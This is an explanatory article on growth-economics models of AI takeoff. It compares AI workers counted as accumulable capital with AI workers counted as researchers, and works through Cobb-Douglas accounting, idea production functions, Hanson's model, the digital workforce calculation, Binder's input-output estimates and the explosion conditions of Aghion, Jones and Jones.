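# AI Labor as Capital and AI Labor as Research in Models of AI Takeoff

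## Growth accounting when workers can be copied

AI takeoff usually means a period in which the capability of AI systems, or the output of an economy that relies on them, rises quickly to a much higher level. Economists and forecasters have built a fair number of mathematical models of takeoff, and most start from an AI system that can do a person's job. Because the system is software, anyone with the chips and electricity can run many copies of it. An AI worker is one running copy that does roughly the work of one person, and replication means adding AI workers by running more copies.

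Suppose that a million AI workers appear. In the capital channel, their owners have them produce goods and services. The copies then resemble machines, because a firm invests in them and part of their output pays for more of them. In the research channel, the copies instead produce ideas that raise the productivity of all other workers and machines. Whether a model counts the million as capital or as researchers changes its growth estimate a good deal, because the two uses have different returns and work at different speeds, and because a million is a tiny addition to the production workforce but a large addition to the world's researchers.

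### Output and its sources

Growth theorists summarize an economy in a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantities of inputs. The standard one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is annual output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is the amount of labor. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. In competitive markets, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, so α equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1−α is the labor share. The multiplier A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not explain. Better methods, designs and organization raise it.

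Taking growth rates on both sides gives the growth-accounting identity, in which g(Y) is the growth rate of Y and so on:

g(Y) = g(A) + α g(K) + (1−α) g(L)

If the labor share is 0.6, capital grows by 3% a year and labor by 1%, then capital contributes 1.2 percentage points to growth and labor 0.6. If output grows by 3%, the remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth. Nobody observes A directly, so statisticians calculate its growth by this subtraction.

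Capital and labor enter the identity in the same way but grow for different reasons. An economy that produces more can save more and use its savings to buy more machines. Capital is thus an accumulable input, meaning that investment can increase its stock. Human labor today is not accumulable, because a rich country cannot convert extra output into extra adults. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the growth literature, attributes much of modern growth to this difference, since the scarcity of labor limits output and has made it profitable for firms to develop technology that makes labor more productive.

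Higher output did lead to more people when the food supply limited population. This ended around 1900 with the demographic transition, when births stopped rising with income. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take the acceleration of growth in the centuries before then as support for the theory of ideas set out below, though they grant that the distant data are open to dispute.

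If AI workers can fill any job, L becomes the sum of human and AI workers, and investment can increase the number of AI workers. In the capital channel, an AI worker counts as capital because its owner acquires it through investment, but it does the work of labor. With L fixed and α at 0.4, doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.4, an increase of only 32%, so saving alone runs into diminishing returns. When investment can double both K and L, output also doubles, and the economy can keep growing without new ideas.

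### Rival inputs and nonrival ideas

The claim that doubling both inputs doubles output rests on the replication argument. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) gives the usual version, in which building a second factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers, should double total output. Land, machines and workers are rival inputs, since a machine in one factory is not available to another. The blueprint is nonrival, since the second factory can use the same instructions without anyone having to invent them again. Returns to the rival inputs alone are therefore constant, and returns to rival inputs and ideas together are increasing. In Jones's spreadsheet example, a million workers need a million computers, but a programmer has to write the spreadsheet code only once.

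Doubling the number of researchers carries no such guarantee. Two teams that do the same work arrive at the same result, and a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first, as Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out. Ideas need an equation of their own. The one in general use goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones:

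dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the increase in TFP per unit of time. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g(A) = δ R^λ A^(−β), which makes the roles of the two exponents easier to see.

The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1 and four times as many if λ = 0.5. The exponent β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 3, a research workforce that once produced 2% growth a year will produce one-eighth of that, 0.25%, after A has doubled. Many papers use φ = 1−β instead of β, while Erdil and Besiroglu use φ for β itself.

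As long as β is positive, a constant number of researchers yields ever slower growth, and steady progress needs ever more research input. Theories with this property go by the name of semi-endogenous growth. For g(A) to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β), which requires

g(A) = (λ/β) g(R)

A technology's level, A, eventually becomes proportional to R^(λ/β), where R is research input. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which A eventually rises after a 1% increase in R.

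### The estimate of 0.32

Most of the literature takes its economy-wide value of r from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper applies growth accounting to ideas, defining research productivity as TFP growth divided by the effective number of researchers. The 2017 working-paper version estimates that number by dividing US investment in intellectual property (mostly research and development, but also software, books and films) by the average earnings of highly educated men. This measure of research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. TFP growth did not rise with it, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

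If λ = 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls (about 5% a year) divided by the rate at which TFP grows (about 1.5% a year), or somewhat more than 3. The working paper has β = 3.4, which would make r about 0.29. Erdil and Besiroglu, among others, use r = 0.32 from the published article, which is equivalent to a β of 3.1. On this estimate, 1% more research eventually raises TFP by about a third of a percent.

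It is unclear how far this estimate of r applies to copied researchers. Trammell and Korinek note that the data identify only the ratio of λ to β, not whether both are high or both are low. The estimate also comes from human researchers, and Trammell and Korinek report an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that their average ability fell as research drew in a larger share of the population. Ekerdt and Wu put r at about 0.6 after removing that effect. Copies of an AI worker are all equally able, so this higher figure may well be more relevant to them.

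Duplication of research effort has the opposite effect. US research effort grew by roughly 4% a year over the period of the estimate, whereas the number of AI researchers could multiply within a year or two, and nobody has observed λ under such conditions. Trammell objects to the functional form, which lets progress become arbitrarily fast as R grows. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements take successive rounds of design and testing. Trammell therefore proposes that effective research input is limited by the scarcer of two things, the number of researchers and the "parallelization technology" for dividing and recombining their work. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can form plans that do not overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

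New copies of an AI worker can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so the ceiling might jump when AI workers take over research. Trammell and Korinek add that a research budget could buy larger AI systems as well as more of them, which might raise λ above its value for separate human brains. Trammell suggests testing this by giving ever larger groups of AI agents one well-defined research problem and measuring their progress over a fixed time.

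### AI labor as hardware times software

How many AI workers there are depends on the chips and on the programs that run on them:

number of AI workers = H × S

H is inference compute, the computing power that runs AI workers. S is software efficiency, here the number of AI workers that one unit of inference compute supports. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek give an example based on an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. The result depends as much on software efficiency as on the number of chips, because at a tenth of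 the brain's efficiency the same chips could run only a million virtual researchers.

This product makes the two channels harder to separate, because research can enlarge the AI workforce just as investment can. H grows largely through investment, like any capital stock, while S grows through ideas. A discovery that halves the computation an AI worker needs turns 10 million workers into 20 million on the same chips. Because the discovery is nonrival, it can spread to every chip without any new factories being built.

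The growth-accounting identity also does not settle how to classify the gain from better software. The gain appears in g(L) if AI workers are counted as labor, but in g(A) if chips are counted as capital and S is not measured. Hardware has a milder version of the problem, since better chip designs raise the computing power that a given investment buys. The estimated returns to research are well above 0.32 for both chips and software. Modelers have to decide where a software improvement enters, and much of the disagreement between models comes from that decision.

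### Doubling production workers and doubling researchers

A worked comparison makes the stakes clearer. Set the labor share at 0.6 and double the workforce that produces goods and services. Output rises at once by 2^0.6, or 52%, because twice as many workers share the same machines. The higher output then pays for more machines. With a constant saving rate, capital returns in time to its old proportion to output, and putting K ∝ Y into the production function gives

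Y ∝ A^(1/(1−α)) L

Output ends up doubled, as the replication argument requires.

The next case doubles research input and holds the production workforce fixed. At r = 0.32, A eventually rises by 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). Capital accumulation magnifies this gain through the exponent 1/(1−α), so output rises by about 45% (a factor of 2^(0.32/0.6)).

Most of that 45% comes late. Output does not change on the first day; only the growth rate of A does. Suppose that λ = 1 and that TFP had been growing steadily at 1.5% a year. Doubling research input raises TFP growth to 3%, which then falls back as ideas get harder to find. Half of the gain in A arrives within about 11 years, and nine-tenths takes about 43. If λ and β are both half as large, r is unchanged, but the first half of the gain takes about 26 years. The data cannot separate λ from β, which is therefore a serious problem for anyone estimating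 takeoff speed.

Doubling production labor therefore raises output more, and sooner, than doubling research labor. But each added worker raises output more in research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US labor force at 165 million, so a million AI workers in US production would add 0.6% to labor and eventually about 0.6% to US output. A million AI researchers would add 10% to the world's roughly 10 million researchers. At r = 0.32, that would eventually raise output by about 5%, and not only in the United States, since other countries can use the ideas too. This calculation assumes that each copy is as good as an average researcher and that an r estimated on US data holds for the world. With the r of 0.6 that Ekerdt and Wu favor, doubling research input would eventually double output, as doubling production labor would.

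These figures all compare levels of output. They include the ordinary accumulation of machines, but they don't allow higher output or better technology to increase the number of AI workers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such feedback loops, one in which advances in technology speed up further research and one in which higher output finances more research. Either loop can turn a one-time rise in the level of output into a lasting rise in its growth rate.

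### Substitution and the shapes of growth

The Cobb-Douglas function contains an assumption about how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution: the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. In the Cobb-Douglas function it equals 1. A more general function lets it vary:

Y = (K^ρ + L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity of substitution 1/(1−ρ)

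When ρ = −1, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5. With labor held at 1, output is 0.5 with one unit of capital and 0.9 with nine. No amount of capital can raise output to 1, because when the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output. Above 1, capital can drive growth by itself, and at ρ = 1 the two inputs are perfect substitutes, so output is their sum. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity between capital and labor is at present no higher than 1, which is why more machines of the existing kind cannot sustain growth alone. An AI worker replaces a person one for one in the jobs it can do. The elasticity that then matters is between those jobs and the work AI cannot do or the inputs it still needs, such as manual work or laboratory experiments.

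Growth is exponential when its rate is constant, so that every doubling takes the same time. It is faster than exponential when the rate keeps rising, even if output remains finite at every date. It is hyperbolic when the rate rises so fast that the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek illustrate hyperbolic growth with a technology whose growth rate is proportional to its level. If the first doubling takes one period, the growth rate has by then doubled too, so the next doubling takes half a period, the one after that a quarter, and infinitely many doublings take two periods in total. No real quantity can become infinite, so something outside the equations must eventually stop the acceleration.

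*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for which kind of growth to expect, based on the percentage by which the flow of new ideas, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1%, counting every loop through which A acts. Growth fades if that percentage is below 1%, is exponential if it is exactly 1%, and accelerates if it is above 1%. In the idea production function with a constant number of researchers, it is (1−β)%, or about −2.1% when β is 3.1, so growth fades. For growth to accelerate, research input has to rise along with A. At r = 0.32, it would have to rise by more than 3.1% for every 1% rise in A.

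## AI workers as capital only: Hanson's model and the digital workforce calculation

If AI workers do no research, faster growth has to come from more capital and labor, or from technical progress that would have happened without them. Economists have built several models with this restriction, which lets them leave out the idea production function and its poorly known exponents. Copying AI workers is then the only new source of growth.

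### Hanson's model

Hanson (2001) gave an early model of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labor, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents are 0.25 on labor, 0.02 on computers and 0.5 on other capital. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep the estimates conservative and to rule out accelerating growth.

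In Hanson's model, computers both help people and replace them. Jobs depend on one another, so a computer that does the accounts well makes the sales staff more valuable, but a computer can also take a person's place within any one job. Which effect dominates depends on the price of computers. While they are expensive, an investor earns more from an ordinary computer than from a machine worker, so nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise along with output per person. Once the price is low enough, the two investments earn the same return. Investors then buy both, and the machine workforce grows as fast as the demand for labor. Because people are competing with machines whose price keeps falling, wages fall at about the same rate, although people who own a constant share of the capital can still grow richer. Trammell and Korinek observe that AI workers could be technically possible all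 along in such a model, with only a change in their relative price needed for this shift to occur.

Steady growth follows from a short formula. Let n be the growth rate of the human population and d the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Let h, m and k be the exponents on human labor, on computers of every kind and on other capital:

g(Y) = [g(A) + h n + m d] / (1 − k − m)

Before the switch, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02. Afterwards machines fill labor's role, so h drops to 0 and m rises to 0.27. Hanson assumed that TFP grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. Growth is then 4.3% a year before the switch and 45% after it, so the doubling time of output falls from 16 years to 18 months.

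Nearly all of this growth comes from the falling price of computers, which accounts for about 41 of the 45 percentage points. If prices did not fall (d = 0), the same formula would give growth of 2.9% before the switch and 4.3% after it, so copying alone adds about 1.5 percentage points. Computers get cheaper because engineers find better chip designs, so the model does include research, but at a fixed pace that AI does not speed up. If prices halved every 2.5 years, the trend that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for AI hardware, growth after the switch would be 37%.

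Hanson tried several variations. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that h falls only to 0.05, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In a version with many kinds of job, computers can go from doing a quarter of them to three quarters in four years, provided that the human advantage differs by no more than a factor of three across that range and output per person grows by 22% a year. A third version, in which technology improves with accumulated production, is far more sensitive to h. Lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 no steady growth rate exists. This sensitivity makes the third version hard to use for forecasting, and Hanson kept to fixed rates of progress.

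### The digital workforce calculation

Copying has so little effect in Hanson's model because of diminishing returns. Erdil and Besiroglu assume constant returns, as the replication argument implies, and calculate how fast the economy could then grow through investment alone. Output is Y = A K^α L^(1−α), with A held constant and α at 0.3. (They write α for the exponent on labor, which here is 1−α = 0.7.) An AI worker has a one-time price c, which covers its hardware and electricity.

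The long-run growth rate takes three steps to derive. Human workers eventually become a negligible part of the workforce, so the productive wealth of the economy is W = K + cL. Output per dollar of wealth is highest when investors divide their money in proportion to the exponents, with 70% going to AI workers and 30% to everything else. Then L = 0.7 W/c and K = 0.3 W, and the production function becomes

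Y = A α^α (1−α)^(1−α) c^(−(1−α)) W

Output is thus proportional to wealth. If people save a fraction s of output, wealth rises by sY a year, and before depreciation both grow at the rate

g = s A α^α (1−α)^(1−α) c^(−(1−α))

The value of A comes from US data for 2019. Output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital give A ≈ 2,337. For c, the calculation assumes AI software as efficient as the human brain, at 10^15 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading data-center chip of 2023, cost about $30,000, with another $30,000 for electricity over three years, and delivered some 1.6 × 10^15 operations per second at realistic utilization. That comes to about $12,500 a year for each AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at a rounded $15,000, which the model treats as a one-time price. With s = 0.2, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country,

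g = 0.2 × 2,337 × 0.54 × 15,000^(−0.7) ≈ 0.30

Growth of 30% a year is the threshold above which Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive.

Growth is proportional to s and to c^−0.7, so a tenfold rise in the price of an AI worker, c, cuts growth by a factor of five. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, a high estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price.

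Depreciation matters almost as much, because chips become obsolete within a few years. If AI workers and other capital both lost 30% of their value annually, growth would fall from 30% to about zero, and the saving rate would have to double to 0.4 to restore it. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. In a more realistic case, AI workers last three years, a depreciation rate of 33%, and other capital depreciates at 5%. If g₀ is the growth rate before depreciation, the steady rate g then solves

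(g + 0.33)^0.7 (g + 0.05)^0.3 = g₀

For g₀ = 0.30, this gives growth of about 9%.

The $15,000 price is also out of date, and it covers a chip and its electricity but not the data center. Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, estimates the capital cost of the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at $35 billion. The data center has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so it cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including buildings and power equipment, or about $31,000 per AI worker at brain efficiency. Spread over three years of continuous running, $31,000 is about $1.20 an hour before electricity.

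| Price of an AI worker | Saving rate | Growth before depreciation | Growth after depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (2023 estimate) | 0.2 | 30% | 9% |
| $15,000 | 0.4 | 61% | 37% |
| $31,000 (2026 data center) | 0.2 | 18% | none |
| $31,000 | 0.4 | 36% | 14% |
| $150,000 (high brain estimate) | 0.2 | 6% | none |
| $150,000 | 0.4 | 12% | none |

Where the last column has "none", savings do not cover the cost of replacing old chips and machines. The 2026 rows are somewhat too pessimistic because the shell of a data center outlasts its chips.

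Software could change these numbers much more than hardware prices have. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running language models at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even a tenfold fall in c would multiply growth before depreciation by five. But software gets cheaper through research, so we have to take these gains as given in a model where AI workers are only capital.

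Slow construction reduces growth less. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if savings take a little over three years on average to become working equipment, growth falls to about 62% of its former value, so a 30% rate becomes 19%.

The calculation also assumes that workers can substitute fairly easily for equipment. In 2019 the United States had about $390,000 of buildings and machines per worker, but the best split of investment at c = $15,000 gives each AI worker only $6,400. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, an AI worker with that little equipment still produces $32,000 a year and costs only $15,000 to add. If every AI worker instead needed as much equipment as a person has now, nearly all investment would go into equipment, and growth would be about 5.5% before depreciation, however cheap the AI workers became. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and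 labor that run from 0.45 to 0.87, below the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. At a saving rate of 0.2, growth would therefore probably be between 5.5% and the Cobb-Douglas result of 30%.

The calculation also leaves out two expenses: robots, with industrial models costing around $100,000 each, and the rise in chip prices that a rush of buyers would cause. An omission in the other direction is that an AI worker running around the clock works more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. More workers can make more of the same goods, but people become richer only if output per human rises, which may be harder without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents of a rich country would multiply output many times without requiring new technology.

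### Nordhaus's tests

Capital can drive growth even if machines don't replace people one for one. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) studied an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is above 1. According to Trammell and Korinek, output then comes to depend almost entirely on capital, and the economy grows at the saving rate times the productivity of capital. Growth is exponential if that productivity is constant, and faster than exponential, though not hyperbolic, if it keeps rising. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital-augmenting technology that improves by 10% a year, in which growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant. Unlike in Hanson's own model, wages also accelerate, because labor remains an imperfect substitute for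 capital and gains value as capital becomes abundant.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach an even stronger result without assuming an elasticity above 1. In their model, production generates data, which make capital more productive and let it perform more tasks. If the capital stock is fixed, machines take over the last tasks very slowly, but if investment can enlarge the stock, growth becomes hyperbolic even when tasks are strong complements.

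Nordhaus also tested whether the acceleration had begun. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six of his tests. If it had begun, productivity and wages should have been growing ever faster, but the growth of both had slowed. Capital should have been getting cheap and plentiful, but prices outside computing were falling only slowly, and the capital stock was shrinking relative to output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were moving in the predicted direction, but at rates that would take a century or more to transform the economy. Nordhaus concluded that the evidence up to 2020 did not on balance support an approaching acceleration. One commenter on the post objected that the tests use a fairly short run of data and depend on an opinionated model of technical change.

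A more basic limitation of the tests as evidence about AI workers is that they can detect only a gradual transition already under way. In the simplest version of Hanson's model, growth and income shares are perfectly steady until the price of a machine worker crosses the threshold, so the tests would come out negative even a year before that.

### Chips, money and power

The digital workforce calculation lets savers buy any number of AI workers at a fixed price. With 2019 US output, a saving rate of 0.2 and 70% of investment going to AI workers, savers spend $2.8 trillion on them in the first year, which buys 90 million at $31,000 each. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips in January 2026 equaled a little over 15 million H100s, enough to run about 24 million AI workers if they were as efficient as the brain.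 The United States alone would have to buy nearly four times that stock in the first year.

Even so, the stock of AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. At that pace, 24 million potential AI workers would become 180 million, the size of the US workforce, in about 20 months. Some of this growth comes from chip research rather than capital accumulation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected slower growth of 2.25 times a year through 2027 and divided it into a factor of 1.65 from more chips and 1.35 from better ones. If that division is roughly right, chip research accounts for more than a third of the growth, measured in logarithms.

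Spending on chips can outgrow the economy only while it is a small share of the economy. Epoch AI notes that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that accelerating the production of computing power further would require dramatic economic changes. Once AI workers receive the largest share of investment that savers will give them, their number can grow only as fast as total investment, apart from improvements in chips and software. The recent growth of the chip stock is therefore a poor guide to long-run growth in the capital channel, which depends on the whole economy.

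Electricity raises the same difficulty. The chips counted in January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, a workforce of 180 million would need about 75 gigawatts, and at New Carlisle's ratio it would need more than twice as much. So far, data centers have been able to get the power they need. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But a data center can draw on an existing grid, whereas a workforce many times larger would need new power stations, which take longer to build than data centers.

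### Factories and robots

An AI worker in a data center cannot pour concrete or repair a turbine. If physical work stayed human, it would limit output, so the capital channel needs robots that can help build more robots. Trammell and Korinek present a condition for this that Mookherjee and Ray derived in 2017. When capital is abundant, one unit of robot labor put into robot production must yield more than one new unit. Output then grows exponentially with no technical progress. If the yield is less than one unit, robots raise the level that output can reach, but growth still stops there.

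*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, took the 2017 US input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and replaced human labor with robots and chips. Binder then used a technique from John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries can expand together while supplying one another. At that rate, physical output doubles roughly every year, with 2017 production methods and no new technology. With construction delays, it still doubles in well under two years. An economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months. For comparison, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, another of Hanson's posts, gives the present doubling time of the world economy as about 15 years.

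With this method, growth depends less on the price of AI workers. Binder finds that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate, whereas in the digital workforce calculation a tenfold increase in c cuts it by a factor of five. The results differ because of the production functions. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, AI workers always take 70% of investment, so their price matters however low it falls. In an input-output table, each industry needs fixed amounts of labor and equipment, so labor becomes a minor expense when it is cheap. The cost of robots seems likely to be modest. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

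Binder's economy grows quickly, despite having fixed proportions like the 5.5% case above, because it makes almost nothing for consumers and puts its output into machinery, materials, energy and factories. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The annual doubling is thus the maximum for an economy that puts nearly all its output into expansion. It measures physical output, which Binder does not convert into GDP because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful. Forethought, a research group that interviewed Binder, reports roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, but the tables cannot show whether owners and voters would choose so much investment.

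The first doublings would be slower. In a simpler 71-sector simulation of the transition, Binder finds that overall production takes several years to double, because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while the chip stock doubles in seven months. Even much costlier ores would slow growth only a little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil would run short after output had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

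Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail before minerals run out. Within a few doublings, AI workers would vastly outnumber people, and if even a small fraction of them did research, technology would be unlikely to stay at its 2017 level. AI labor would then contribute to growth as both capital and research, the case for which Davidson and colleagues derive a single explosion condition.

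## Aghion, Jones and Jones: automating goods compared with automating ideas

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same description of automation first to the production of goods and then to the production of ideas. Any difference in growth between the two cases therefore comes from whether the AI workers produce goods or ideas. The paper became a book chapter in 2019, and Charles Jones has since posted a corrected version.

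Aghion, Jones and Jones model all work as tasks. Each unit of a task takes one unit of labor or, if technology can automate the task, one unit of capital. An AI worker is therefore capital whether it makes goods or does research. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at a finite date.

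### Example 1: capital does every goods task

If capital does everything in goods production, output is Y = AK. Let s be the saving rate and d the rate at which capital wears out. Capital then grows at sA − d, and output grows at

g(Y) = g(A) + sA − d

Suppose a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year (A = 0.5), people save 20% of output, and capital wears out at 5% a year. If A never changes, output grows by 5% a year forever, as in the capital-only calculations. If A rises by 1.5% a year, growth starts at 6.5% and reaches 16.5% after 46 years, when A has doubled, and 36.5% after another 46. This is a Type I explosion. The AI workers in this example make only goods, so the rise in A has to come from another source, such as human researchers.

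Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, adds that A does not have to grow exponentially. A fixed number of human researchers raise A ever more slowly but without limit, so the growth rate of output also rises without limit. But the acceleration can be very slow. With β at 3.1 and A rising by 1.5% a year at first, a fixed research workforce needs about 160 years to double A, and output is then growing by about 15% a year. We therefore learn little about takeoff speed from knowing that an explosion is Type I.

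### Example 2: capital does every research task

The second example reverses the roles. People make all the goods, so Y = AL, and capital does all the research:

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

This is the usual idea production function with λ = 1 and capital as the research input. Savings pay for the capital, so dK/dt = sAL before depreciation. Aghion and colleagues write φ for 1−β and show that the explosion is Type II whenever φ > 0, that is, whenever β < 1.

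The proof starts from the two growth rates. If we ignore depreciation and choose units in which sL = 1, they are

g(A) = K A^(−β) and g(K) = A/K

Multiplying them removes K and leaves g(A) g(K) = A^(1−β). The next step is to show that A eventually grows faster than K. If they grew at the same rate, A/K would be constant, and so would g(K). But g(A) equals (K/A) A^(1−β), which would keep rising with A, so the two rates could not stay equal. Once g(A) is the larger of the two, its square exceeds their product:

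g(A) > A^((1−β)/2)

The growth rate of A, g(A), is therefore at least A^ε, where ε = (1−β)/2 is positive. If g(A) exactly equaled A^ε, an economy starting from A₀ would reach infinity at time 1/(εA₀^ε). The economy in the example reaches infinity sooner.

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives a version without equations. Each technological step requires twice as much research as the one before, but also makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many robot inventors, so each step takes a fifth as long as the last. If the first step takes a century, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year, and infinitely many steps together take 125 years.

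The difference from Example 1 comes from the nonrivalry of ideas. When AI workers make goods and A is fixed, doubling their number also doubles the investment in new ones, so their growth rate stays the same. When AI workers do research, each idea they find raises the output of every person in the economy. Doubling both K and A doubles the resources for new AI researchers, as before, but it more than doubles the flow of new ideas if β is below 1. Capital and ideas together have increasing returns, and both can grow, capital through saving and ideas through research.

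The requirement that β be below 1 is demanding. For a general λ, it becomes λ > β, or r above 1, and the economy-wide estimate of r is only 0.32. Trammell and Korinek infer that automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth if the population were constant. If the population were growing and r were one third, automating research would raise long-run TFP growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Growth could still be rapid for as long as spending on chips can grow faster than the economy.

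### Example 3: capital does some of the tasks in both sectors

Aghion and colleagues next let capital do a share α of goods tasks and a share f of research tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. With L workers and N human researchers, both constant in number,

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = K^f N^(1−f) A^(1−β)

The exponent σ is the percentage by which output rises when A rises by 1%. If A is TFP, σ is 1.

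Trammell and Korinek give a quick way to find the explosion condition. If capital stays in proportion to output, then K ∝ A^σ K^α, so K ∝ A^(σ/(1−α)). Substituting this into the idea production function gives

g(A) ∝ A^(σf/(1−α) − β)

The growth rate rises with A if the exponent is positive, that is, if

σf / ((1−α)β) > 1

The paper uses β for the automated share of research tasks, written as f here, and 1−φ for the parameter written as β here. In the paper's notation, the condition is σβ/((1−α)(1−φ)) > 1.

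In *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, Jones (2026) calls the left side the loop gain. Better ideas raise output, higher output allows more investment in capital, and the added capital does more research. The factor σ/(1−α) measures the effect of ideas on capital, and f/β measures the effect of capital on ideas. When the loop gain is above 1, each round of the loop leads to a larger one.

The quick derivation isn't a proof, because capital falls behind output when growth accelerates. The published proof had a mistake in its last step, which Trammell found and corrected. Jones's note contains a shorter proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. It replaces A and K with a = A^β and k = K^(1−α), which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Leaving out constants and depreciation,

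da/dt ∝ k^p, where p = f/(1−α)

dk/dt ∝ a^q, where q = σ/β

Dividing the second equation by the first gives k^p dk ∝ a^q da. Integrating both sides shows that k^(p+1) eventually becomes proportional to a^(q+1), and therefore

da/dt ∝ a^η, where η = p(q+1)/(p+1)

If η is above 1, each doubling of a takes less time than the last by a constant factor, and growth is hyperbolic. η is above 1 exactly when the loop gain, pq, is above 1. Depreciation cannot prevent the explosion, because it grows only in proportion to k while the feedback grows faster.

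In the paper's numerical example, α, φ and the automated share of research tasks all equal one half, so people still do half of the tasks in each sector. The loop gain is then 2σ, and growth explodes if σ is above one half. With σ = 1, η is 1.5. Each quadrupling of A eventually takes 71% as long as the previous one, so if one takes ten years, A becomes infinite 34 years after it began.

But φ = 1/2 means β = 1/2, which implies that ideas get harder to find far more slowly than the estimates indicate. If β is 3.1 and everything else stays the same, the loop gain is only 0.32. For a general λ and σ = 1, the condition simplifies to rf > 1−α. This means that returns to research, multiplied by the automated share of research, must exceed the share of goods production that still depends on labor. The table applies this condition to several values of r.

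| Returns to research (r) | Share of goods tasks capital must do if it does half of research | Share if it does all of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (economy-wide estimate) | above 84% | above 68% |
| 0.6 (Ekerdt and Wu) | above 70% | above 40% |
| 1 | above 50% | any share above zero |

Capital's share of income is now about 40%. If r is 0.6, an economy that fully automated research but left goods production unchanged would be at the threshold. If r is 0.32, that economy would be well below the threshold, and AI would also have to take over much of goods production to reach it.

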